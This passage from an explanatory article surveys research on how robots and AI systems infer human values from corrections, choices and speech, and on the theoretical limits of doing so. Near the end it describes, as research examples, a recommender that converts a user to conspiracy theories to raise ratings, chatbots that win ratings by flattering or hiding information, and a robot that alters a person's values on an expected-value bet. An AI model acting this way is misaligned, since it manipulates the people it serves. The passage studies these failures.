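The robot then assumes that Ana's choice is Boltzmann-rational, so she is more likely to push towards paths that have a low cost under her own weights. An exact calculation would compare the corrected path with every other possible path, which takes too long. Comparing it only with the planned path gives

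P(corrected path | w) ≈ exp(−w · (F_corrected − F_planned))

The full formula also has a term for Ana's effort, but that term doesn't depend on w and has no effect on the answer.

By itself, this formula would favour absurdly large weights, because the more Ana cares about the laptop, the more likely her push becomes. Bajcsy and colleagues therefore also assume that the true weights are probably close to the current ones:

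P(w) ∝ exp(−|w − w_old|² / 2α)

Multiplying the two probabilities and taking the logarithm gives

−w · (F_corrected − F_planned) − |w − w_old|² / 2α

This is highest where its derivative with respect to w is zero, so

w_new = w_old − α(F_corrected − F_planned)

If a feature falls when Ana pushes, its weight rises, because she seems to want less of it. The number α controls how much one push can change. (Bajcsy and colleagues write the weights as rewards instead of costs, which turns the minus sign into a plus.)

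Suppose α is 0.5, and the robot starts out caring only about short paths.

| Feature | Planned path | Corrected path | Old weight | New weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closeness to the laptop | 5 | 2 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Path length | 4 | 5 | 1 | 0.5 |

Under the old weights, the planned path has a cost of 4 and the corrected path a cost of 5. The new weights raise these costs to 9.5 and 5.5, so the robot will now go round the laptop without being corrected.

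But Ana may not have meant the second change. The corrected path is longer only because it goes round the laptop, yet the robot treats the extra length as something she wanted. If the weight on length had stayed at 1, the robot would accept up to 1.5 extra units of length to reduce its closeness to the laptop by one unit. With the weight at 0.5, it will accept up to 3. After two more pushes with the same effect, the weight on length would be negative, and the robot would prefer longer routes even when they took it no farther from the laptop.

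This method also greatly simplifies the robot's problem. *Physical Interaction as Communication* (Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2021), a longer account of the research, notes that the most general version of the problem is an assistance game, in which the robot would plan for everything it might still learn. The robot in the paper instead keeps a single best estimate of the weights and plans as if that estimate were right, so it never has a reason to ask Ana a question.

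In simulation, Losey and colleagues compared a robot that updates its weights after each push with one that bends its path but leaves the weights unchanged. The second robot needed more corrections, because each push changed only part of its path. The learning robot avoided the laptop on its own after four corrections. Learned weights can also carry over to other parts of a task. For example, a robot pushed closer to one table will also move closer to the next.

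### Ten people and a robot arm

Bajcsy and colleagues recruited ten people from the Berkeley community, all with technical backgrounds, to correct a robot arm as it carried a cup. The arm tilted the cup in one task, carried it too high above the table in another, and passed over a laptop in the third. Each participant did every task twice with impedance control and twice with the learning method. Part of the goal was to intervene as little as possible.

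With the learning method, participants used significantly less force and spent less time pushing, and the arm's movements were closer to the correct ones. Participants also rated both robots on several seven-point scales, where higher scores are better.

| Rating | Impedance control | Learning |
|---|---|---|
| Understood what the person wanted | 1.70 | 5.10 |
| Needed little correction | 1.25 | 5.10 |
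| Was predictable | 4.90 | 4.70 |
| Worked with the person | 1.80 | 4.80 |

The difference in predictability wasn't significant. One participant said the learning robot sometimes seemed to "fall into another mode" after a hard enough push and then do things correctly. People could see that the robot's behavior had changed but couldn't tell what it had learned.

The results show that learning from pushes saves effort, but impedance control is easy to beat on these measures because it can't learn anything. The robot also had very little to learn, because its designers had already given it the relevant feature for each task, such as the distance to the laptop, and it needed to find only one weight. That weight didn't represent the participants' own preferences. Bajcsy and colleagues couldn't observe those, so they chose the right behaviour themselves and showed it to the participants beforehand.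 The study therefore tested how well a robot can be taught a known objective, and didn't test how well it would learn what Ana herself cares about.

### One feature at a time

It is hard to push an arm with seven joints in exactly one way. Someone who lowers a cup towards the table may also tilt it by accident, and the robot will then learn that tilted cups are good. *Anca Dragan Teaches Robots How to Behave* (2018), from Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), describes a follow-up paper that addresses this by having the robot learn one feature at a time. The robot calculates how much the push changed each feature, then updates only the weight of the feature that changed most.

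In the laptop example, closeness changed by 3 and length by 1. The robot raises the weight on closeness to 1.5 and leaves the weight on length at 1, which is probably what Ana meant. But this result depends on the units. If a programmer converts the length from metres to centimetres, it changes by 100 instead of 1, so the robot updates the weight on length and leaves the weight on closeness unchanged. Losey and colleagues avoid this problem by scaling all the features to have the same sensitivity.

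In their simulations, the two rules gave the same results when a simulated person pushed perfectly. When the person tended to accidentally pull the arm towards their own body, they had to correct the robot in an average of 5.24 time steps if it updated every weight, compared with 3.56 if it updated one weight at a time.

Twelve people then tried both rules on a real robot arm. In one task, the arm carried a cup too high. In the other, it also held the cup at the wrong angle.

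| Measure | Only the height was wrong | Height and angle were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Match between final and true weights | No significant difference | One at a time better |
| Final angle of the cup | One at a time better | One at a time better |
| Final height of the cup | All at once better | One at a time better |
| Updates in the wrong direction | Fewer with one at a time | Fewer with one at a time |

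Surprisingly, the rule that assumes people correct one thing at a time did best when they had two things to correct. The rule only limits what the robot learns at each moment, so people can still correct both, one after the other. The poor result for height in the simpler task is harder to explain. Perhaps the robot ignored the intended change in height when an accidental tilt was larger.

Participants thought the robot with the one-at-a-time rule understood their corrections better and made them undo fewer mistakes. But they knew which rule the robot was using, which may have influenced their ratings. There was no significant difference in how long or how hard they pushed, or in how successful they felt.

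### Pushes that no known feature explains

Both rules assume that the robot's list of features includes whatever the person is trying to correct. Suppose Ana wants the arm to stay farther from her body, but the robot only has a feature for height above the table. She pushes the arm away, which also lowers it slightly. The robot can't represent what she wants, so it learns that she likes mugs near the table. Keeping a probability for each possible weight wouldn't help, because every weight would still apply to height.

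Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces*, proposed checking whether the push makes sense before learning from it. People tend not to waste effort. If Ana had wanted only to lower the arm, she would have pushed straight down. The robot therefore finds the smallest push u* that would have had the same effect on the features it knows about, and compares it with her actual push u:

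β = k / (2(|u|² − |u*|²))

Here k is the number of independent directions in which she can push. As in Boltzmann-rational choice, β measures how reliably she seems to act on the features the robot knows about. In two dimensions, where k is 2, suppose she pushes with a force of 10 sideways and 2 downwards. A downward push of 2 alone would have lowered the arm just as much, so β is 2/(2 × (104 − 4)), or 0.01. If she had pushed only 0.5 sideways, with the same downward force, β would be 4.

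To interpret these numbers, Bobu and colleagues recorded pushes whose purpose they knew and measured how β differed between relevant and irrelevant ones. The robot can then estimate the probability that a new push concerns something on its list. The lower this probability, the less it changes its weights. The researchers report that the method reduced unintended learning in a user study with a real robot arm.

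The check will still miss some mistakes. If Ana pushes the arm straight down because it is blocking her view of the television, the push is an efficient way to lower the arm, so the robot will draw the wrong conclusion. The robot may also ignore a clumsy person who does care about height. Even when the check works, it only stops the robot from learning something false, and the robot still doesn't know that Ana wants more space.

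Two later methods let people teach the robot a feature that isn't on its list. In *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2020), a person moves the arm from a position where the missing feature is strong to one where it is weak. Ana could hold the arm right next to her body and then move it away. The robot learns from these movements how to calculate the new feature, and then how much weight to give it. In experiments with a robot arm, this took less data and generalised better than an approach that had to discover missing features from whole demonstrations.

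*Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2023) describes a neural network that learns the reward from a mixture of demonstrations, pushes and comparisons, without a list or any other prior knowledge of what the person might want. The robot can therefore learn concerns that its designers never thought of, but people can't read those concerns from the network, as with a chatbot's reward model.

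### Adding words to the push

A few words can resolve much of the ambiguity in a push. If Ana says "watch the laptop" as she moves the arm, the robot has less reason to infer that she wants a longer path. *QuickLAP* (2025) combines speech with pushes. A language model infers which features her words refer to and how her preferences about them seem to differ from the robot's current weights. The robot then uses both this information and the push to update the weights.

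The researchers tested a robot arm that had to avoid an obstacle while making progress towards its goal, and measured the average squared error in the learned weights.

| Information used in the update | Error |
|---|---|
| Push only | 0.102 |
| Words only | 0.043 |
| Words and push | 0.044 |

Words cut the error by more than half, but adding the push to the update made no difference. The "words only" method had some information about the push, because the language model's prompt described it. The researchers say using the push directly matters more when the feedback is noisy or the words are ambiguous. This test doesn't show that, but it seems plausible, since "careful!" could refer to many things.

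QuickLAP still works with features that the robot already has. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) uses a language model to change the list of features. The person watches the robot and says what is wrong, without touching it. The language model receives the current list and the person's sentence, and proposes a new list that would explain the correction. One sentence may call for several kinds of edit, including making a feature more general. For instance, if Ana says "keep the coffee away from my laptop", the model could use the description "electronic" to write a feature that also covers her phone.

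This could fix the biggest weakness of learning from pushes, which is that somebody has to think of the features in advance. It also combines the two approaches to design. The robot's values are still a list that people can read and edit, but suggestions for new features come from a network trained on huge amounts of text. The network may have learned that coffee damages electronics, but it can still be wrong about Ana. She might not mind coffee near her old phone, and she can only object if the robot shows her the new feature.

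A robot can also identify which of its features it has too little information about. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) starts from the idea that people keep a feature steady across demonstrations when they are optimising it. Suppose Ana carries a mug four times and passes the laptop at distances of 39, 40, 40 and 41 centimetres, while the mug's height above the table is 5, 12, 30 and 45 centimetres. The robot can be fairly confident about the distance but should ask about the height, because Ana may not care about it, or she may care but have found it hard to control. The robot tells her in plain language which feature it is unsure about and requests demonstrations that address it. This method recovered the reward significantly better than asking at random or just collecting more demonstrations.

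All these methods need an objective that the robot can update. Many recent robots don't have one. Like the data-driven kitchen robot, they use a network called a vision-language-action model. *What Can One Sentence Fix?* (2026) describes a way to correct such a robot without retraining it. After watching a video of a failure, a person writes a sentence saying which way the arm should have moved, how far and when. The system then adds a small adjustment to the arm's commands for that part of the task. If Ana writes "move left" as the correction for when the arm nears the laptop, the arm will move left at that point in later attempts. But the network stays the same and nothing records why she made the correction, so if she puts the laptop on the other side of the table, the same correction could move the mug towards it.

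### Robot scouts and their commander

Zhu and his colleagues have studied how a robot can learn priorities by working with someone on a task. *In situ bidirectional human-robot value alignment* (Yuan, Gao and colleagues, 2022) reports one such study, in which a person commands three robot scouts in a browser game. The scouts must cross an unfamiliar 20-by-20-square map. On the way they can pursue four goals: saving time, investigating suspicious devices, exploring the map and collecting gold. Only the commander knows how much each goal matters, and the commander can communicate only by accepting or rejecting the scouts' proposed routes.

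The scouts start with a weight of 25% on each goal. They assume that the commander is more likely to accept a route if it improves the plan under the true weights θ:

P(accept) = 1 / (1 + exp(−βθ · (f_with − f_without)))

Here f_with and f_without are the expected results for the four goals with and without the proposed route, and higher is better.

Suppose a route would add 4 points for investigating devices and lose 2 for time. With equal weights and β at 1, its advantage is 0.25 × 4 − 0.25 × 2 = 0.5, so the scouts expect the commander to accept it with a probability of 62%. If the commander accepts, a learning rate of 0.1 raises their weight on devices to 38% and lowers their weight on time to 16%. A rejection would have changed the weight on devices more, cutting it to 3%, because the scouts expected the commander to accept and they learn more from an answer they didn't expect.

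Yuan and colleagues also have the scouts assume that the commander is trying to teach them. In each round, the commander can answer the three proposals in eight ways. The scouts work out how each answer would have changed their estimate, and assume the answer they received is the one that brings them closest to the truth.

Teaching is easier when the teacher knows what the learner currently believes, so the scouts propose the routes that look best to them, even when other proposals would be more informative. If all three routes avoid suspicious devices, the commander can see that the scouts have underestimated how much investigating them matters. Some commanders also received explanations. A brief explanation gave a route's main benefit, such as saving time, while a full one also described its drawbacks and how the scouts' priorities were changing.

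Yuan and colleagues analysed data from 135 psychology students at two Californian universities, 45 in each group. They measured how closely the scouts' ranking of the goals matched the true ranking, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They also asked the students what they thought the scouts' priorities were.

| Group | Scouts' final agreement with the true ranking | Students' understanding of the scouts | Average playing time |
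|---|---|---|---|
| Proposals only | 0.2 | Didn't improve | 20.8 minutes |
| Brief explanations | 0.4 | Improved | 22.5 minutes |
| Full explanations | 0.5 | Improved, and was the most accurate | 32.3 minutes |

If there are no ties, a score of 0.5 means the scouts ordered 75% of the pairs of goals correctly, and 0.2 means 60%. Explanations clearly helped the scouts learn, even though the scouts were the ones giving them. The difference between brief and full explanations wasn't significant on this measure, so the extra ten minutes mainly helped the students understand the scouts. Neither kind of explanation made students trust the scouts more, perhaps because the scouts always reached their destination.

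An agreement score doesn't measure how large the weights are. If the true weight on time is 70% and the other goals have 10% each, an estimate of 28% for time and 24% for each of the others gets the ranking right, but scouts that used it would take far too many detours. Yuan and colleagues did not test whether better agreement improves the team's performance, leaving that to future work. All three groups also used the same learning algorithm, so the experiment doesn't show how much the scouts gained from assuming the commander was teaching them.

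Science and Technology Daily's *Fostering Robots' Value Alignment with Humans* (2022) reported that the research gives machines a "heart" and lets robots "read" human values. The scouts inferred four percentages, which were the weights on goals the researchers had chosen. The researchers also assigned each student one of seven sets of weights at random, so a student who loved exploring might have had to act as though only time mattered. Like the studies of pushing, this study tested whether a robot can recover weights on a few preset features.

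It did so with very little data, as the students played about 16 rounds and gave roughly 48 yes-or-no answers. This gives some support to Zhu's slogan of "small data for big tasks", but the scouts could learn quickly because people had already supplied the four goals, a way to measure progress on each and a model of how a commander gives feedback. If the commander had cared about a fifth goal, such as keeping the scouts away from a village, the scouts could not have learned it from any number of answers.

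### Comfortable chairs and folded shirts

An earlier project from Zhu's circle studied values that people reveal without trying to teach anyone. *Inferring Forces and Learning Human Utilities From Videos* (2016) used videos of people choosing where to sit. A camera can't measure pressure, so the system simulated the physics of a seated person and calculated the forces on each body part. It then learned a comfortable range for each force from people's choices.

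Suppose people regularly choose seats that put 2 to 6 units of pressure on the lower back, and pass over seats that put 1 or 9. The system can infer that the comfortable range is about 2 to 6. It can then predict that a new chair that puts 8 units of pressure on the lower back will be uncomfortable, even if the chair looks nothing like the ones in the videos.

This comes closer to discovering what people care about than the scout experiment does, because the people in the videos made their own choices and nobody told the system how much pressure is too much. But the researchers decided in advance that comfort depends on forces on the body, so the system was still fitting numbers to features they had chosen. Comfort is only one reason to pick a chair. Ana may sit on a hard chair because it is at the desk where she works. The researchers recognised this and included the tasks a person carries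 out in a scene as part of that person's utility.

Zhu's group has applied a similar idea to videos of people folding clothes. Someone who folds a shirt presumably prefers how it looks afterward, so a program can learn to score the folded shirt above the crumpled one. A robot can then look for folds that raise the score. Nobody has to write down what a well-folded shirt looks like, so this method depends less on preset goals than the scout game does. But the robot learns only the aim of one task, not whether Ana would rather have it fold her shirts or stop and answer the door.

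BIGAI has more recently turned to robots that use large language models. Li, Jiao and colleagues (2025) argue in *In-situ Value-aligned Human-Robot Interactions with Physical Constraints* that a household robot should not only complete its tasks but also learn people's preferences and apply them in later situations. They built a benchmark of everyday household activities and a framework that makes the robot consider both these preferences and what is physically possible. For example, a robot might learn that Ben likes his books on the top shelf and then have to decide what to do when the shelf is full. Such preferences cover more of life than four goals in a game, but they are still about how to do particular jobs.

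## When does behaviour fail to reveal values?

For the robot arms and the scouts, researchers had usually listed what a person might care about and supplied a formula for how people choose. Without that help, a robot could watch Ana for years, predict everything she does and still be wrong about what she values. This can happen for several reasons, some much harder to deal with than others.

### Different rewards, same behaviour

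Besides a reward of zero everywhere, many less obvious rewards fit Ana's behaviour. One family comes from potential-based shaping, which changes a reward function R₁ into

R₂(s, a, s′) = R₁(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here the action a leads from state s to state s′, γ is the discount, and Φ assigns each state a number of the designer's choice. Suppose γ is 0.9 and Φ is 10 in the kitchen and 0 everywhere else. Under R₂, Ana gains 9 extra points for entering the kitchen and loses 10 for leaving it. If she leaves one step later, the loss is discounted to 0.9 × 10 = 9, which cancels the gain. If she stays, she loses a point at every step, and the discounted total is still zero. Ana therefore acts the same whether she loves entering the kitchen and hates leaving it or has no feelings about it.

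We can also move reward between the possible results of a single action. Suppose carrying a mug over the laptop ruins the laptop 10% of the time.

| What Ana might care about | Reward if the laptop survives | Reward if it doesn't | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damage to the laptop | 0 | −50 | −5 |
| Mugs passing over laptops, whatever happens | −5 | −5 | −5 |
| Getting rid of the laptop | −10 | +40 | −5 |

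All three rewards have the same average, so they predict the same detour.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that if people are Boltzmann-rational and the robot knows β, these are the only two kinds of change that leave behaviour the same. People's mistakes help the robot because someone who sometimes picks the second-best option reveals how close it was to the best, while someone who never errs reveals only which option is best. All the rewards that fit a Boltzmann-rational person's behaviour rank every policy in the same order, so the robot can use any of them as long as nothing in its environment changes.

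But if Ana buys a mug with a tight lid, the first reward in the table lets the robot take the short path, while the second still makes it walk round the laptop. With the third, the robot would seek out the laptop if its mug were sure to spill. A change in the discount can be just as harmful. A robot that used R₂ with a discount of 0.89 would gain 9 − 8.9 = 0.1 points each time it stepped in and out of the kitchen, and if Φ were 10,000 there, it would gain 100. Skalse and Abate measure the distance between reward functions on a scale from 0 to 1, and prove that two rewards that fit the same behaviour can be 1 apart after even a tiny change in the discount or in the effects of actions.

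A robot can reduce this ambiguity by watching people in more than one environment. If Ana takes the short path once her mug has a lid, the robot can discard the second reward. In theory, a robot that saw optimal behaviour under every possible set of physical rules could remove all the ambiguity except harmless differences, such as whether every reward is doubled. Nobody can arrange that for Ana, but a few well-chosen changes to the living room would probably resolve the ambiguities that matter there.

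### What people want and how they plan

More environments don't help with the next problem, which Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) describe in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. Ana's behaviour depends on what she wants and on how she turns those wants into actions. Armstrong and Mindermann call the second part a planner, p. It takes a reward function R and produces a policy, p(R), and the robot can observe only that policy.

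When the robot assumed a β of 1, Ana's detour round the laptop raised the probability that she cared about it from 50% to 89%. If the robot instead assumes that she chooses badly on purpose, β is −1 and worse options are more likely. The probability that she takes the detour is then 0.88 if she doesn't care about the laptop and 0.05 if she does, so the same detour lowers the probability that she cares from 50% to 5%.

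The robot can't discover the right β by watching for longer. Every planner p has an opposite, −p, defined by −p(R) = p(−R), so −p(−R) = p(R). This means that a person who wants the opposite of everything Ana wants, and plans in the opposite way, behaves exactly as Ana does. This person likes long walks and wants coffee to pass over laptops, but she tends to choose whatever she likes least, so she takes the detour 95% of the time. She matches Ana with or without a lid, and in every other room.

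When theories fit the data equally well, scientists often choose the simpler one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. By this measure, some of the simplest explanations are absurd. In one, Ana wants nothing, and her planner produces her usual behaviour whatever its input. In another, she is perfectly rational and wants only to do exactly what she does. Both require little more than a description of her behaviour. A realistic explanation also has to describe her biases, which can be very particular. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine.

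Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture, but don't prove, that the realistic explanation is longer. Their result about opposites is firmer. Reversing both the planner and the reward takes only a few extra lines of code in any reasonable programming language, so simplicity can't distinguish Ana's values from their exact opposite.

People still often judge what others want, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share "normative assumptions", beliefs about what counts as sensible behaviour that they can't get from observation alone. One such assumption is that people are more likely to choose what is better for them (β is positive). That rules out the opposite Ana, but the robot needs further assumptions about how habits work if Ana goes round the laptop out of habit, because a chair used to block the short path.

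Another possible solution is to look inside the planner. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, Alice is playing poker against Bob and holds a very strong hand. Bob can beat it only with four tens, but he has been betting with great confidence. Alice stays in. She may want the money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win, or she may want to flatter Bob by losing and have judged from his confidence that he has the tens. If Alice were a computer program, her code could show which estimate she used and whether she was hoping to win. But this works only if a variable called "probability of winning" really represents that probability, and the same caution applies to a part of the value component called "health".

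### A slightly wrong model of choice

The robot's assumptions about Ana may be sensible but slightly wrong, and some of these errors are harmless. If her true β is 2 and the robot assumes 1, it will infer rewards twice as large as the real ones, which leaves their order unchanged. According to Skalse and Abate, this is the only kind of error that the Boltzmann model is robust to if the robot has to rank every policy correctly. If the robot only has to identify the best policies, Ana can make mistakes in almost any pattern, provided that the best action is always her most likely one.

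Errors about her discount are worse. As with the kitchen, two rewards can produce identical behaviour in Ana but be a distance of 1 apart when the robot evaluates them with its own discount. Since the robot sees the same behaviour in both cases, it will infer the same reward, which must be at least 0.5 away from one of them. Two rewards that far apart on this scale are almost unrelated. The same problem arises if the robot is slightly wrong about what Ana's actions lead to.

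People may not discount future rewards at a constant rate. Psychologists often find that a hyperbolic curve fits people's behaviour better. On such a curve, a reward A after a delay of D days might be worth A/(1 + D). Suppose Ben can have a slice of cake worth 10 today or a larger one worth 15 tomorrow. He values them at 10 and 7.5, so he takes the small slice. If both offers are ten days further off, he values them at 0.91 and 1.25, so he prefers the large one. A robot that assumes a constant discount rate can't explain this switch by impatience, so it might conclude that Ben likes today's cake better than other cake. A robot arm makes a similar mistake when it learns from an accidental tilt as if it were intended.

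These proofs concern the worst case and don't show how often large errors occur. Skalse and Abate cite experiments by Chan, Critch and Dragan in which wrong models of people led to large errors, but the errors shrank as the models improved. Better models of people therefore seem worth having, even though none will be exact. Skalse and Abate also recommend checking learned rewards carefully and combining inverse reinforcement learning with other sources of data.

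### Choices people wish they didn't make

A robot that could predict every choice a person would ever make would know their preferences, but Sotala argues that preferences aren't the same as values. A drug addict may want a drug and also want not to want it. Wanting and liking depend on different processes in the brain, and researchers can suppress one without affecting the other. If someone reaches for their phone thirty times during dinner and never enjoys it, a robot that relied on their choices would still put the phone within reach.

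*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) criticises a view it calls preference matching, which holds that an AI system is aligned with a person if it satisfies their preferences as fully as possible. Supporters of this view already accept that preferences can change, can be antisocial and are hard to infer. The paper argues that researchers can't properly solve these problems while they treat preferences as basic. In Ben's case, the robot would have to consider why he habitually uses his phone and why he wants a quiet dinner.

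Sotala suggests instead that human values are concepts that a person's brain has linked to past rewards, and that now feel good or bad in themselves. "A quiet dinner" would be one of Ben's values because the idea itself appeals to him, whatever he does with his phone. A machine would first work out what Ben finds rewarding, then map his concepts and the feelings attached to them, and use this map to predict how he would rank new situations.

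Sotala acknowledges that the theory isn't yet specific enough to make new predictions and doesn't fully explain why people act against their higher desires, which is what makes Ben's case difficult. He also gives liking priority over wanting, mainly because that seems intuitively right to him. But people value some things they don't enjoy, such as sitting up with a sick child, so this priority is also a normative assumption, and a debatable one.

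The robot could ask Ben which of his choices he stands by. This would often help, but his answers may be unstable. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a study by Slovic and Tversky in which people disagreed about the rational answer to a puzzle about gambles, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. Even the order of survey questions can change what people say about their values.

### When the system changes the person

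If a question can shift Ben's answer, a machine that talks to him every day may partly create the values it is trying to learn. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that preferences form through interaction, so preferences recorded at one moment may misrepresent a person's longer-term commitments. It adds that if we judge a system only by whether it satisfies preferences, we cannot tell whether it respects people or shapes what they want.

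Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, show how a system could come to change a user's values without anyone intending it. In their example, a recommender system can show a user conspiracy theories. He hates the first one and rates it −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, so he rates each later one +100. After three recommendations the total is 100, so a system that maximises his ratings over three or more steps will convert him, even though his original self would have wanted it never to start.

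The same numbers could describe a child who hates her first piano lesson and loves all the later ones. Most people would be glad that someone made her go, which suggests that we shouldn't always count only the original self. Carroll and colleagues likewise note that a different story can make the influence seem desirable without changing the mathematics. An algorithm that has only the ratings therefore can't distinguish corrupting someone from educating them.

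Carroll and colleagues compare eight answers to the question of whose judgment should count.

| Whose judgment counts | Main problem |
|---|---|
| The person at each moment | The system gains by making people easier to please |
| The person at the end | Earlier objections count for nothing |
| The person at the start | Old values can become locked in |
| The person as they would have developed without the system | The system can't help anyone develop further, and harmful influence is still possible |
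| The person at each moment, with no influence allowed | The system may do almost nothing |
| The person at each moment, looking only one step ahead | Clickbait still pays, and the system is less capable |
| One "correct" set of values | Someone has to choose it |
| Every version of the person, each of whom must do at least as well as without the system | Often only doing nothing qualifies |

Reinforcement learning from human feedback most resembles the case in the second row, because people rate a chatbot's answer after reading it. The chatbot can therefore get higher ratings by flattering them or hiding information from them.

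Respecting someone's starting values can also end badly. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it makes him unhappy. An assistant that follows this ambition pushes him into poetry and, when he finds he hates it, keeps pushing because his original self would have approved.

The last row is the most attractive, because it permits only influence that every version of the person would accept. It would forbid converting the user to conspiracy theories, but it would also forbid the piano lessons if the numbers were the same. Carroll and colleagues conclude that there may be no simple solution. They remain cautiously optimistic, because people manage to help friends whose wants are changing, even without a theory of how to do it.

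### What the replies fix

| Reply | What it helps with | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Watching people in many environments | Rewards that happen to fit one environment | Opposite values combined with opposite planning |
| Assumptions about psychology | Absurd planners, and some errors about how people choose | Whether a habit is a mistake or something the person values |
| Several kinds of evidence | Errors that affect only one kind | Errors common to all of them, and changing values |
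| Asking questions | Doubts the robot already has | Possibilities it hasn't considered, and answers that the question itself changes |
| Staying uncertain | Confident action on a wrong guess | Values that aren't among the robot's candidates |

The middle three replies depend on one another. Speaking is also behaviour, and the opposite Ana would say exactly what the real one says, so Ana's words aren't independent evidence about her. The robot has to assume that people usually mean what they say. This assumption is modest, but it doesn't settle what to do when Ben's words and actions conflict. Liscio and colleagues gave more weight to people's words in such cases, but they took that rule from a philosopher, not from their survey data.

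Armstrong and Mindermann point out that a machine that stays uncertain about someone's values may still act on an unlikely theory of them if the possible gain is large enough. Suppose a robot can leave Ana as she is, which is worth 10 points, or alter her so that she wants only to stare at a wall. It assigns a 1% chance to the theory that the altered Ana's wishes are what count. If that theory is right, satisfying those wishes is worth 2,000 points, and otherwise it is worth nothing. Altering her then has an expected value of 20 points, so the robot does it, despite assigning a 99% chance that this is wrong. Designers could forbid such actions, but they would then be specifying a value themselves.

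### Writing the values down instead

A written value system avoids some of these problems. If a designer sets the penalty for wetting the laptop at 50 points, the robot doesn't have to infer that number from Ana's walks across the room, so the penalty doesn't depend on whether she is rational or how much she discounts the future.

But if the designer set the penalty by watching people like Ana, they faced the same ambiguities as the robot and probably settled them by intuition. If they asked her, the question may have suggested her answer. Writing values down therefore shifts most of the problem from the robot to the designer, although Ana can at least read the penalty and object to it.

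A robot given a broad written value, such as comfort, must still infer what makes Ben comfortable, and his phone habit can mislead it as easily as before. BIGAI's agents could make the same mistake when they pick up values by watching others, copying bad habits as values.

A fixed list of values doesn't deal with changes in what people value either. In Carroll and colleagues' table, such a list belongs in the row for one "correct" set of values, and they see nothing wrong with that choice if the values lead to good behaviour. Even then, the system may turn people against the values on the list, as the assistant turned Derek against poetry. The list's author could add a rule against changing what people want, but a robot that followed it strictly couldn't teach a child to read, because children who can read start wanting books.

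## What evidence is there that value-driven design works better?

People can read and correct a written value system, but that doesn't show that such a system makes a machine more capable or better behaved. A fair comparison between a value-driven agent and a data-driven one would be better evidence. BIGAI has proposed a test that could be used for this, and Zhu's team says that its own agent, TongTong, has come first in an evaluation.

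### The Tong test

Peng, Han and colleagues (2024), including Zhu, argue in *The Tong Test* that no fixed list of tasks can establish general intelligence, because if 100 tasks are too few, so are 101. Their test, named after the Chinese word for "general", would put an agent in a simulated world with objects and people and keep generating new tasks.

They define a task as a pair of sets, T = (φ_initial, φ_target). Each set contains every state s of the world that meets certain conditions, written fᵢ(s) = tᵢ. If the task is to fill a cup, the condition might be that the amount of water in it goes from 0 to 200 millilitres. The colour of the cup and the position of the chairs don't matter. A program can therefore create new tasks by choosing other conditions and building scenes to match.

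The test rates five abilities: vision, language, reasoning, movement and learning. Each has five levels, based partly on the milestones psychologists use for infants. Values also have five levels, which rise from survival needs through emotional and social values to the values of a group. An agent gets six scores, one for each ability and one for its values. Cleaning a table, for example, might require level 2 in vision, level 3 in movement and reasoning, and level 2 in values.

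To measure values, the testers set up a scene and give the agent no goal. For example, they might leave a cup on the edge of a table. If the agent moves it somewhere safer, they take this as a sign that it values safety. The paper's other examples include a crying baby, a hundred-dollar bill on the floor beside spilled coffee, and a small child who asks for sharp scissors.

These scenes test whether an agent notices what needs doing, which Zhu considers a mark of general intelligence. But an agent might move the cup for any of several reasons, and testers can't tell which from a single scene. They could learn more by varying the scene.

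| Why the agent moves cups | Glass at the edge, above tiles | Paper cup at the edge, above carpet | Glass in the middle of a messy table |
|---|---|---|---|
| It values safety | Moves it | Leaves it | Leaves it |
| It values tidiness | Moves it | Moves it | Moves it |
| It has a habit of moving cups away from edges | Moves it | Moves it | Leaves it |

The scoring rule also needs more detail. Peng and colleagues rate an agent by the highest level at which it can complete tasks, but don't say how often it has to succeed. An agent that succeeded by luck in 10% of scenes would have a 65% chance of reaching a level with ten scenes if one success were enough, but almost no chance if it needed eight.

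A high score wouldn't necessarily support value-driven design either. The paper allows an agent's values to be explicit, implicit or a mixture, and accepts that an agent can learn them from people's preferences. A language model that moved the glass would get the same credit as TongTong. The test measures what an agent does, so it can show that one design is better only if researchers compare agents that differ in design and little else.

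Peng and colleagues don't score any system. A blog post about the paper, *Tong Test for Artificial General Intelligence* (2023), is positive about its direction but notes that the paper proposes features of general intelligence and doesn't exactly set out an operational test. The post also argues that a sufficiently powerful narrow system could pass any such test, so people would still need to know how the system works.

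### Eight household tasks

BIGAI has since put a ranking online. Its website, *Artificial General Intelligence Evaluation System*, lists value and the five abilities as the six dimensions of the test. But the ranking covers only eight household tasks and has no score for values. The top five models listed are Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash, o3, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 3.7, in that order, and don't include TongTong.

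The ranking has no date, but its scores match those reported for 17 models in *Evaluating Multimodal Large Language Models with Daily Composite Tasks in Home Environments* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, September 2025). The researchers came from BIGAI and Peking University. All scores are out of 100.

| Task | Gemini 2.5 Pro | o3 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting objects | 48.0 | 54.0 | 36.0 |
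| Selecting gifts | 68.1 | 65.9 | 69.1 |
| Building blocks | 10.0 | 10.0 | 3.8 |
| Jigsaw puzzle | 5.0 | 6.4 | 6.0 |
| Understanding buttons | 3.3 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| Setting tables | 26.7 | 14.3 | 28.7 |
| Tidying rooms | 22.8 | 18.8 | 16.0 |
| Packing luggage | 12.4 | 10.3 | 9.5 |
| Average | 24.5 | 22.9 | 21.5 |

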